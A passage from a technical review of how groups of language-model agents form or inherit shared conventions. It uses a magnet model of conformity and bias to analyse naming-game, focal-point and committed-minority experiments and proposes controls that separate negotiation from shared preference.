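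The GPT-4o results for "White" and "African" also fit the 1/h² law better. If the bias strength in each formula is set to match the winning share of 0.720 among 10 agents, the formula for sharpened choices predicts a share of 0.967 among 100 agents, close to the measured 0.981. Tanaka's formula for proportional copying predicts that "African" would lose about one run in 13,000, but it lost nearly one in 50. These results cover a single word pair, and the lean in the measured table is not constant, so they don't establish which law fits other pairs or models.

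The time to agreement gives conflicting evidence. If drift picks the winner, the number of rounds should be proportional to N, as Tanaka found. If an imbalance of about 1/√N grows exponentially, the number of rounds should grow as the logarithm of N. Flint and colleagues found logarithmic growth in the most common time to agreement at intermediate sizes, before it levelled off in populations large enough to have only one winner. Both studies used GPT-4o, so a difference between language models can't explain the disagreement, but their prompts differed. Flint and colleagues offered points for matching and showed agents their own past choices, while Tanaka's agents had no payoffs and saw only the labels they had heard. Tanaka's timing tests also used groups of at most 32 agents, a range in which the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

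A direct test would vary the bias and leave everything else alone. The measured tables make this cheap:

1. For each memory, average the chance of M with the chance of Q after swapping the labels. This removes all label bias but keeps the way agents respond to matches and misses.
2. Multiply the odds of M in every memory by e^h, with h equal to 0.04, 0.02 and then 0.01.
3. For each h, find the population size at which M wins 73% of runs. With 1,000 runs at each size, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

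If that size doubles each time h is halved, the agents follow the 1/h law, and if it quadruples, they follow the 1/h² law. Running the test on tables from both kinds of prompt would show whether the payoffs or the memory contents explain the different timing results.

Whether agents copy proportionally or sharpen their choices affects how precisely an experimenter must measure bias. With α = 0.2 and 10,000 agents, a bias under proportional copying begins to matter at h = 0.00002, which means a speaker with an even belief says M 50.0005% of the time. With choices sharpened at T = 0.5, the bias would need to be about 0.006, or 50.16%. Detecting the larger lean by repeated sampling takes a few hundred thousand answers, while detecting the smaller one would take tens of billions.

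## Measuring conformity and bias separately in groups of agents

Agents who all give the same answer may be following one another, or each may prefer that answer on its own. They have a convention only if they are following one another. The magnet model represents the tendency to follow others as conformity (J) and the preference for one answer as the field (h), and an experimenter can estimate both from an ordinary record of agents' choices.

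### Estimating J and h from a log

For each choice, the log has to show what the agent picked and what its neighbours' choices were at the time. Score the options +1 and −1, and let k be the sum of the neighbours' scores. An agent with four neighbours then has a k of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. For each value of k, the experimenter finds the share P of choices that were +1 and converts it to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), also called the logit. If agents follow the magnet's formula, the log-odds lie on a straight line:

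logit P(+1) = 2(h + Jk).

Here h and J are in units of noise, so they already include the factor β from the earlier formula. J is now the pull of a single neighbour. J is half the slope of the line, and h is half its height at k = 0.

Take an invented log with 1,000 choices at each value of k.

| Sum of neighbours' scores, k | Choices of +1 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 269 | −1.0 |
| −2 | 500 | 0.0 |
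| 0 | 731 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 881 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 953 | 3.0 |

The log-odds rise by 0.5 per unit of k, so J = 0.25. At k = 0 the log-odds equal 1, so h = 0.5. The ratio h/J is 2, so the bias has the same effect as two additional neighbours on +1. When three neighbours are on −1 and one is on +1, k is −2, the bias and the neighbours cancel, and the agent is equally likely to choose either option.

We can also use these numbers to separate the effects of bias and conformity on a majority. If the agents ignored one another, bias alone would give an average of tanh(0.5) = 0.46, with 73% of agents on +1. With conformity, the mean-field equation becomes m = tanh(4 × 0.25m + 0.5), which gives m = 0.88, or 94% on +1.

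The method works poorly on a group that has already agreed. Nearly every choice in the group's log has k = 4, which determines the sum h + 4J but barely constrains h and J individually. An experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the neighbours' answers by hand, including combinations that rarely occur, and showing them to a single agent.

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) similarly changes what an agent sees and measures how far the agent's stated opinion moves towards a neighbour's. The result differed between models and stayed the same when the prompt was reworded, but a control showed that agents were responding to evidence in general, not specifically to social influence. A J fitted to a log has the same ambiguity, because an agent that treats its neighbours' answers as hints about the right answer will follow them even if it gains nothing by matching.

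### Three small models on a grid

De Nobili fitted J and h for three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B. The grids held 100 to 1,225 agents, each with four neighbours, and the sampling temperature ranged from 0.05 to about 3.2. The fit added half a choice to each option's count to avoid infinite log-odds where agents always gave the same answer.

At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias h of about 2.8 and a conformity J of about 0.35. The bias was therefore as strong as the influence of eight neighbours, and no agent had more than four. According to the fit, an agent whose neighbours all disagreed with it would still choose its favoured word 94% of the time. If the agents ignored one another, 99.6% of them would choose that word, so conformity could add almost nothing.

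For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero at every temperature, while h fell from about 2.7 to nearly zero by a temperature of 0.3. Mistral's J was around 0.1 to 0.2, with large uncertainty. Its h was about 1.3 at a temperature of 0.4 and remained substantial at much higher temperatures.

Comparing the usual coding with the one that swaps "yes" and "no" gives the same picture. In the grids of 400 agents, Llama's average was about +0.8 in one coding and −0.8 in the other, and Phi-4-mini's was about +0.65 and −0.65. The results for the two codings did not overlap, so the groups were following the word. If they had broken the symmetry spontaneously, each coding would have produced some runs of each sign. (With six runs, the smallest number De Nobili used, a symmetric group would favour the same word every time about once in 32 attempts.)

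Mistral's averages were about +1.0 and −0.5. A preference for a word can't by itself explain the difference in size, because swapping the labels everywhere should give a mirror image. Different starting states could explain it, as could the way the program handled replies that were neither "yes" nor "no".

### Why falling noise can look like a phase transition

An external field removes the threshold at which a cooling magnet becomes ordered. The average magnetization instead rises smoothly in the field's direction as thermal noise falls, which physicists call a crossover.

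Phi-4-mini shows how closely a crossover can resemble a transition. If J is zero, the average is tanh(h), so it rises from 0 to 0.99 as the temperature falls and h goes from 0 to 2.7. A plot of agreement against temperature would look like that of a magnet becoming ordered, even though no agent had influenced another.

A large grid of Llama 3.1 8B agents would not have become ordered even without the bias. With no field, a large grid of this kind becomes ordered only if J exceeds about 0.44, and Llama's J peaked at about 0.35.

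De Nobili also measured how the largest fluctuations grew with the grid's width, L. At a true transition of the standard type for such a grid, they grow as L^1.75. The measured exponents were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral. If all three models underwent the same kind of transition, their exponents would be the same. De Nobili treats Phi-4-mini's match as a coincidence, since agents that don't influence one another cannot produce that transition.

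Some of this growth may come from pooling the two codings. The measure is the variance of the absolute value of m, multiplied by the number of agents and divided by the temperature. For Mistral, averages of 1.0 in one coding and 0.5 in the other alone give a variance of 0.0625. If the gap were the same in a group of 1,225 agents at a temperature of 1.2, it would contribute about 64 to a reported peak of about 80, even if the average barely moved within each run.

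These results show that a group can agree without having a convention, but they are weak evidence of what the same models would do in a coordination game. The prompt listed the neighbours' states and ended with the question "What state would you like to have?" It offered no points for matching and gave no other reason to care what the neighbours had chosen. A low J under that prompt doesn't show that the agents would ignore a partner if matching earned points.

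De Marzo and colleagues found a strong preference between the words "yes" and "no", so using them also makes a large h likely. In De Nobili's preliminary tests, changing the prompt could greatly change the balance between J and h.

Conformity can keep a group on an option that its members individually disfavour. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fitted the strength of conformity and bias for nine models. It tested Gemma 3 27B on about 100 pairs of opinions, and in more than 60% of them conformity was strong enough, relative to bias, for the group to remain on the disfavoured option. "Renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" was an exception, because bias was too strong for the disfavoured option to last.

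De Nobili proposes using h/J to measure how far to trust a group's agreement, with lower values meaning more trust. A high ratio is a useful warning of shared bias. But a low ratio can also mean that agents copy whoever answered first, and copied answers add little evidence about which option is right.

### Debates at low temperature

Okawa studied groups of agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. In one task, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, and Okawa measured bias as the share they put into US assets. In another, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Here, Okawa measured bias as how often the judges preferred their own model's answer. Both debates lasted seven rounds.

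At sampling temperatures below about 0.5, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds of interaction and performed worse. At higher temperatures, the initial bias had less effect.

A low temperature can produce agreement without interaction. Suppose an agent on its own picks one option 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, its odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, so it picks that option 98% of the time. Ten such agents would nearly all agree before reading any messages. Because the temperature was the same throughout, the increase in bias after the first round is better evidence of conformity than the final agreement.

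To separate conformity from bias, Okawa used simpler tasks and added a bias of known size. Groups of 11 agents chose between the neutral symbols O and I, or assigned a job to Jane or John, then updated their choices after seeing the others' answers. Okawa used a setting in the models' programming interface to raise or lower one option's score before sampling. Varying this setting provided contrasts that the log of a settled group lacks. Okawa then estimated each model's conformity and bias by fitting a version of the magnet's formula to how the average changed from one round to the next.

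In the Jane and John task, the Llama models and the base version of Qwen3 235B had little gender bias but clear conformity. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest conformity. GPT models had negative conformity values, meaning their agents tended to move away from the group's average. With the neutral symbols, biases were smaller but conformity was similar. By contrast, *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* found no frontier model that moved away from a neighbour's opinion by default. The two results come from different measures and prompts, so the negative values may not reflect a general tendency of GPT models.

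Mixing models made the change from disagreement to consensus more gradual. Okawa compared groups of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek with groups containing one of each. As the push varied, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the uniform groups, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Conformity and bias values fitted to the uniform groups closely predicted the mixed results. Each model's response follows an S-shaped curve, and models with different biases switch options at different points. A mixed group's response averages these curves, so it rises more gradually than any one of them.

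Okawa also mixed agents with different sampling temperatures, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. In the investment task, groups with temperatures of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 had a bias score of 0.898, compared with 0.918 when every agent used 1.5. That difference is about one and a half times its standard error. Investment returns also rose, but by less than the standard error of the increase.

Neither the investment task nor the judging task is a symmetric coordination game, because portfolios earn different returns and one answer may be better than another. The choice between O and I is closer to one, but agents were only instructed to update their answers and had no reward for matching.

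### Personas, messages and questions with an answer

In their study of more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents, El and colleagues found that neighbours had far more influence than they did on the grid. (They rescaled the inputs before fitting, so the strengths they found for connections are not directly comparable with the values of J from the grid.)

A model using only the persona and the question, without neighbours' influence, scored between 45% and 50% on held-out questions for GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 60% for Gemma-3n-E4B. Guessing would score 50%. Adding the actual connections, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly ones, produced the large improvement described earlier.

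That scoring gives changes of opinion as much weight as the much more common cases where agents keep theirs. On a plain count of correct predictions, the advantage is smaller and sometimes disappears. For Qwen3.5-9B on political statements, the fitted model correctly predicted 71.9% of opinions over the whole run from the starting opinions alone. Assuming that no agent would change its opinion was right 74.8% of the time.

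In the fits, friendly neighbours always pulled agents towards their own opinion. Unfriendly neighbours usually did too, but much more weakly, and they clearly pushed agents away only when GPT-4o-mini discussed political statements. This makes it hard for two opposing camps to last unless the agents' personas keep them apart.

El and colleagues then varied the noise in the fitted model, without changing the language models' sampling temperature. The group's average stayed near zero at high noise, settled into a lasting pattern at low noise, and was least stable at some level in between. For every model and type of question, the fitted noise was below that level, in the range where small majorities tend to grow. This agrees with the observed groups, whose members became more certain over time and mostly ended either in consensus or in two firmly opposed camps.

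The choice of questions helps explain why conformity mattered so much. El and colleagues asked each agent every candidate question eight times and kept the questions with the most varied answers, because a group whose members always give the same answer has nothing to discuss. This selection also removed the questions with the strongest biases, so a comparison with the "yes" and "no" grid partly reflects which questions each study used.

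Some bias remained. On mathematics problems, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that gave one of the two labels fell from 39% to 16% over the run, although each label was correct equally often. On political statements, three of the four models drifted to the right.

On mathematics problems, all four models were also influenced more by a friendly neighbour with the correct answer than by one with the wrong answer. The simple formula, however, gives supporters of both options the same J. If one option's supporters have more influence, two neighbours who support it no longer cancel out two who support the other, and the difference acts like a bias even when h is zero. An experimenter looking for spontaneous symmetry breaking therefore has to check both that h is zero and that J is the same for both options.

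### When agents see the whole group

In the earlier study by De Marzo and colleagues, first released in 2024, each agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions. In 20 runs with groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached full agreement every time, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did.

Conformity weakened in larger groups for most models, so De Marzo and colleagues could estimate the group size at which it becomes too weak for full agreement within a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. Across these models, the limit rose steeply with scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests, so these figures for models from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to the limits of current ones.

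An inability to count does not explain the weaker conformity. When asked for the most frequent letter in a nearly balanced list of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo followed majorities much more strongly when the same kind of list showed the opinions of "friends".

The limit of 30 for Llama 3 70B is compatible with the letter game, in which 200 agents running on the same model agreed. An agent in the letter game sees only its last five rounds, each with one partner, so its prompt doesn't get longer when the group grows from 24 to 200. An agent that sees the full list of opinions in a group of 200 has to respond to 199 at once.

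A simple rule shows why short memories can be enough. Suppose agents choose between two letters, and each names the one that most of its last five partners named. If 60% of a large population names M, a random sample of five has an M majority 68% of the time, so the lead grows. If 95% names M, the sample has an M majority 99.9% of the time, so the remaining dissent nearly disappears. These percentages don't depend on population size. A larger group may take longer to agree, but its agents don't become less responsive. The size limits from the full-list experiment therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, not to agents who meet in pairs.

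### What models, prompts and incentives explain

The four main studies asked agents for quite different things.

| Study | Options | What agents saw of others | Main influence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Nobili | "Yes" and "no" | States of four neighbours | Bias |
| Okawa | Symbols, names, portfolios and judged answers | Latest answers | Conformity and bias, depending on the model |
| El and colleagues | Mathematics answers and political statements | Messages from connected agents | Neighbours' opinions |
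| De Marzo and colleagues | k and z, swapped at random | Everyone's current opinion | Conformity, usually weaker in larger groups |

Differences between models matter, because Okawa found both positive and negative conformity under the same prompts. The labels and the wording matter too, even for a single model. When De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of their prompt, Llama 3 70B responded to majorities very differently under two of them.

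The effect of incentives is much less certain. None of the four studies rewarded agents for matching, so they can't show how much of the disagreement over J and h comes from the lack of rewards.

The letter game did reward matching, and its published probabilities allow a rough estimate of conformity, J, and bias, h. Here M counts as +1, Q counts as −1, and k is the latest partner's letter. After a single failed round, a Llama 3.1 70B agent names M with probability 0.951 if its partner named M, and 0.005 if its partner named Q. The logit formula then gives J = 2.06 and h = −0.58, so conformity is about three and a half times as strong as the bias, which favours Q.

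This model is larger than the Llama 3.1 8B on the grid, and the labels and prompt are different too, so the contrast can't be attributed to the reward alone. The result does show that a Llama model can respond much more strongly to a partner's choice than to its own bias.

The bias also changes with memory. After two rounds in which the agent and its partner named opposite letters, with both switching letters between rounds, the same calculation gives J = 0.38 and h = +0.48. Conformity is now weaker than the bias, which favours M, the letter that later won all 40 runs. An experimenter studying agents with memory therefore needs to estimate the bias separately for each kind of history and to know how often each kind occurs.

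## Tests of whether agents negotiate a convention or already share it

If all copies of a language model tend to choose the same letter, they can match from the first round without influencing one another. The experiment may also be in their training text, which could include papers on how groups settle on a shared name.

These two explanations make different predictions. If agents share a ranking, they should agree immediately and on the same letter in every run. An agent that has read about the game might have learned to repeat a name that has just worked, but it wouldn't have learned which name to start with.

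### What the models know about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models in the letter game may already have learned how such games go. This would be data leakage, in which a model is tested on something that was in its training text. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting that play would converge on one option.

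The paper's title claims only that leakage and real convention-forming would look the same from outside. In the abstract, Barrie and Törnberg call leakage the better explanation. Their questions show that the models have the knowledge but not that agents use it when they choose a letter, which supports only the weaker claim.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a game with equally good options has no right answer to remember, so knowing the game doesn't help an agent choose between Q and M. They also asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, and every model answered one opponent in all five attempts. Most research on the naming game concerns populations, so the researchers infer that the models were not drawing on it.

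Always repeating a success would also stop a group from agreeing. Suppose two agents match on Q while two others match on M. If all four keep their letters, they will fail to match whenever an agent from one pair meets an agent from the other. Some agents have to give up a letter that has worked for them before the whole group can agree.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the matched one after a success, which would make repetition trivial. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule is standard in the naming game and treats every name alike, so it can't explain why some names win more often. Their published probabilities also support them, since the Llama 3.1 agent occasionally named the other letter after a match, and that letter must therefore still have been available.

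The reply is convincing about which letter wins, but less so about where the agents' strategy comes from. Both sides rely on what models answer when asked about the game, which may differ from what drives their choices in it. But a strategy learned from a textbook can still require interaction. (Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention research showing that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium in coordination games.) An agent that has learned to repeat what works has to play before it knows what has worked. Leakage therefore weakens the claim that language models form conventions as people do, but it doesn't show that they agree without interacting.

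### Instant agreement and a shuffled list

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game on twelve open-weight models as part of the SILICA benchmark. As in the letter game, groups of 24 agents chose from ten names and remembered their last five interactions. Bin Tareaf recorded a convention once at least 95% of the last 50 interactions were matches, and stopped a run after 3,000 interactions.

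Of the twelve models, eight formed conventions in every run, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B did so in 90% of runs, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 7B never did. Whether a model could name the game when asked did not predict how it behaved. This is some evidence against leakage as the main explanation, although twelve models is a small sample.

For comparison, Bin Tareaf simulated the minimal naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions to reach consensus. Six of the language models passed the 95% test after 50 interactions, the earliest possible point. In the five of these with full surviving records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions. Most agents made their first choice during those 20 interactions, with an empty memory, so they could not have negotiated it.

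However, every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program counted an unreadable reply as a vote for the first name. The agents might have shared a favourite name, or just a habit of picking the first name listed. To separate these explanations, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random ordering of the names and replaced unreadable replies with a random name.

Seven of the eight models in this test still reached a convention in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The five models with full records needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, and Gemma-2 9B needed 250 instead of 130. The eighth model, Qwen2.5 7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Bin Tareaf reports that shuffling did not change the speed of R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training. If R1-Distill was one of the seven, that is hard to reconcile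 with the range of 1.5 to 2.6. If each model had three runs, as Qwen2.5 7B did, success in all three is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

Much of the time to agreement comes from the 95% test. A group that passes after 75 interactions has had at most two misses in the last 50, so it had largely agreed after 25, when each agent had played about twice. By the same reasoning, a group that passes after 129 had largely agreed after 79, when each agent had played six or seven times.

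The agents did respond to experience in those games, since the share of matches would have stayed about where it began if they had ignored their history. But the five models still settled on the same name, so a shared preference determined which name won, and interaction led the remaining agents to adopt it. In the magnet's terms, this is explicit symmetry breaking. List position had also affected the outcome for R1-Distill, since its groups moved from A to E once the order varied.

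Bin Tareaf first interpreted the instant agreement as retrieval from memory, but dropped that conclusion after this control. Even with shuffled lists, the fastest groups agreed about 28 times sooner than agents in the minimal naming game. The choice of names may partly explain this, because SILICA's pool includes A, which Llama 3 agents usually choose first in the 26-letter game.

### Personas and reversed payoffs

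Bin Tareaf also changed parts of the prompt unrelated to the names, including the persona, a short description of the agent's character. Laying out the persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced Phi-3's success rate from 90% to zero. With a self-interested persona, groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents went from never forming a convention to always forming one. None of the changes affected the success rates of the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models.

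Given these reversals, treating a failure as evidence that a model can't form conventions is risky. Llama 3.1 8B evidently can form them when given a different persona. The count of ten out of twelve therefore describes the models under one prompt.

Another version of the game rewarded mismatches. Agents who follow those payoffs should avoid one another's names, and with ten names even random choice would produce mismatches 90% of the time. Bin Tareaf reports that the finding on conventions "is not reversed" in this version and counts that as a sign of robustness. However, the result seems to weaken the case for negotiation. If groups keep agreeing when they lose points by doing so, the payoffs don't explain their agreement, and a shared favourite or a remembered script becomes a more likely cause.

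### Focal points

A one-shot game removes the history. Two players who choose once, without communicating, can agree more often than chance only because of something they already share. Schelling called an option that stands out to both players a focal point. If two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match, random choice succeeds one time in 100, but people often pick 1, 50 or 100.

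*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with one of three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or coordinate with a partner. The researchers asked each question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options.

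Their score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. With K options and n answers, of which n_j chose option j, it is

K × Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Random choice scores about 1, and full agreement scores K. If 90 answers to a five-option question split 60 to 30 between two options, the score is 2.75. The table gives average scores under the basic prompt, with each model family scored separately.

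| City | Players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam | Llama 70B models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam | Qwen 72B models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | People | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham | Llama 70B models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham | Qwen 72B models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The "pick" column is the most informative because that instruction gives players no reason to match anyone. People told to pick agree little more than chance would predict, while models agree almost as much as when they are told to coordinate with a partner. The models' above-chance agreement under "pick" is 81% to 87% of their above-chance agreement under "coordinate", compared with 14% to 17% for people.

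Trying to coordinate didn't help the models on a Nottingham question about prizes. They scored 2.71 out of 5, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when just picking. People mostly chose "win money" and scored 4.33.

Different options may stand out to models and to people. People guessing a partner's choice among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly picked 2000, while many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number. More reasoning did not reliably help models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option, which produces agreement only if everyone sees the list in the same order. Models from the same family also agreed more often than models in a mixed group, as a shared preference would predict.

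### When a "natural" convention isn't shared

Agents with no focal point would do better to notice that they lack one. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game named Cat & Dog. (Zero-shot coordination means working with an independently developed partner without practice, a problem for which researchers have also devised training methods.)

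One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. The other, Bob, is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. This deducts 5 points, leaving the pair with a safe 5. Either player can instead end the game for a point or less.

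"Light on" could mean cat or dog equally well. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, signalling earns an average of 20p − 10 points, which beats the guaranteed 5 points for removing the wall only when p is above 0.75. For strangers with no convention, p is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean cat. In one failed game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either meaning, then chose cat as the meaning anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading "the natural convention" and guessed dog.

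GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points over 100 games with copies of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Both would have done better by always removing the wall. Agents did worse when told that their partner was a copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

Among newer models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in 11% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49% and Claude Opus 5 in 74%.

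Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that could play both roles. This setup distinguishes a convention that one program follows from one that a model produces every time. The table gives average points in Cat & Dog.

| Model | One program in both roles | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
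| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini's programs all used compatible signals, so copies of Gemini would agree here without any negotiation. Claude's programs each had a convention that worked, but two of them usually clashed. Copies of Claude would have to form a convention by interacting. (Each model wrote only six programs, which makes the middle column rough.)

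Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, which would pair "cat" with "off", but the models didn't always order the light's states alphabetically. Some put "on" before "off" and made the light mean cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so darkness meant cat. In German, the order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*. In a similar game with cards 1 and 2 and signals A and C, the new labels gave the programs a shared convention. They converged on pairing A with 1, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points out of 10.

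A repeated game from the same study provides better evidence of negotiation. In Permuted Levers, two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and score a point whenever they match. Each player sees the levers under its own random numbering, so a shared liking for lever 1 doesn't help. Players who chose at random would score 2 on average, while players who chose at random until they matched and then kept choosing the same lever would average 6.4. Playing with copies of themselves, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 6.08 and GPT-5.2 scored 7.24. Agents can't reach such scores without responding to what happened in earlier rounds, although these games involved only two players.

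### Isolating spontaneous symmetry breaking in a group

Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, applied a similar safeguard to groups by redrawing the option names and the order of the neighbours in every query. In one experiment, twelve agents, six going in each direction, moved around a three-lane track and tried to avoid collisions. In five runs every lane became one-way, with the inner lane running anticlockwise in two and clockwise in three.

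A preference for a name can't explain those lanes, so this is plausibly a case of spontaneous symmetry breaking. But a two-to-three split is compatible with a true anticlockwise share from about 5% to 85%, and avoiding collisions is a different task from matching names. Wang also asked four recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to choose at random between two equally good options. Their answers were fixed or depended on the labels, so instant agreement remains a risk in groups of current models.

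An experiment on naming could combine these safeguards:

1. Generate two new random strings for each run, and assign them to the two options by coin toss. Shuffle the order of the options for every agent in every round.
2. Before the run, give a single agent the symmetry test, using a range of memories and their mirror images, to find out which string it favours and after which histories. Even random strings need this check, as the Llama 3 groups showed.
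3. Run the group with shared labels, so that all 24 agents see the same string for the same option. Record whether the string favoured in step 2 wins.
4. Run it again with split labels, so that 12 of the agents see the strings exchanged. The program translates each partner's choice into the agent's own labels. A shared favourite now pulls half the group towards each option.

As in the letter game, each version would need about 200 runs to reveal a modest bias. The main outcomes would mean different things:

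| Shared labels | Split labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Group agrees | Group does not agree | Agreement depends on a shared preference |
| Group agrees, usually on the favoured string | Group agrees | Agents negotiate, but bias picks the winner |
| Group agrees, on the favoured string about half the time | Group agrees | Spontaneous symmetry breaking |

If agents with split labels fail to agree, they might still be able to negotiate, because a strong bias could keep the two halves apart even if the agents respond to their partners. The mirror-image test would show how strong that bias is.

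This design would not fully satisfy Barrie and Törnberg, who doubt that unusual symbols can hide a familiar game and suggest inventing a game that no model has seen. A model could still recognise the structure of this game and know that it makes sense to repeat a successful choice. But it could not have learned from its training data which of two newly generated strings to choose, or which string its partner sees for the same option.

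## Overturning an established convention

A group that has settled on one option can change to another if enough of its members insist on the new one. Researchers test this with a committed minority, meaning agents who always use the new option. The critical mass is the smallest share of such agents that converts everyone else. It is about a tenth of the population in a standard model, and was about a quarter in an experiment on people. Among language-model agents it has ranged from zero to the whole population, depending on the language model, the options and the position of the committed agents.

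### A committed minority acts like a field

In the magnet model, let a share p of the agents always choose +1, while the rest start on −1. Write m for the average of the rest. The average of the whole population is then (1 − p)m + p, and the rest settle where

m = tanh(β(J((1 − p)m + p) + h)).

Multiplying out the inner bracket gives J(1 − p)m + Jp + h. The term Jp stays the same whatever the other agents choose, so the committed agents affect them exactly as an extra field would. The committed agents also weaken the support for the old option, because the influence of the other agents on one another falls from J to J(1 − p).

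As with an ordinary opposing field, the old state disappears when the rest can no longer correct small dips in their agreement. Writing K for βJ(1 − p) and s for √(1 − 1/K), this happens when

βJp + βh = Ks − artanh(s).

With βJ = 1.5 and no bias, the left side is 0.135 and the right side is 0.133 at p = 0.09, so a committed 9% of agents is just enough to overturn the convention. A field acting alone must reach 0.14J to overturn it. Committed agents can do so with a push of only 0.09J because they also weaken conformity.

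A small bias changes the answer considerably:

| Bias of the other agents | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 0.05J towards the old option | 12% |
| None | 9% |
| 0.05J towards the new option | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, and the values behind them do not come from any language model. An agent with a bias of 0.05J picks its favoured option 54% of the time when the population is evenly split. This small bias makes one convention twice as hard to overturn as the other.

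The change at the threshold is abrupt. With no bias and slightly fewer than 9% of agents committed to the new option, about a quarter of the rest use it at any moment. If slightly more than 9% are committed, that share eventually reaches 93%. If the committed agents then leave, the others keep using the new option, an example of the hysteresis described earlier.

Stronger conformity raises the critical mass. Without bias, the critical mass is 24% at βJ = 3 and approaches 50% as noise approaches zero. It can exceed 50% only if the agents are biased against the new option. A high threshold could come from either conformity or bias, so a single measurement can't separate them. Measuring the threshold in both directions helps, because conformity raises both thresholds while bias raises one and lowers the other.

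### A tenth in theory, a quarter among people

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, worked out the threshold for the naming game with two words. Everyone starts on the old word, B, except for a share p who always say A. Let n_A and n_B be the shares of agents who are not committed and know only A or only B, and n_AB the share who know both. In a large, fully mixed population, n_B changes at the rate

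−n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_AB n_B − p n_B.

The last term counts agents who hear A from a committed speaker and add it to their lists. The two positive terms count agents who knew both words and went back to B after a successful exchange using it. Below the threshold, agents forget A about as fast as the committed speakers teach it.

The two processes stop balancing at p = 9.8%. Just below that point, about 65% of the population still knows only B, 16% knows both words, and 10% is uncommitted but has switched to A. Just above it, everyone ends up using A.

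In a finite population, even a minority below the threshold eventually wins, because chance sometimes carries the group over the barrier. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in a large population the change would practically never happen. Above the threshold, the time grows only logarithmically, so a million agents take about twice as long as a thousand.

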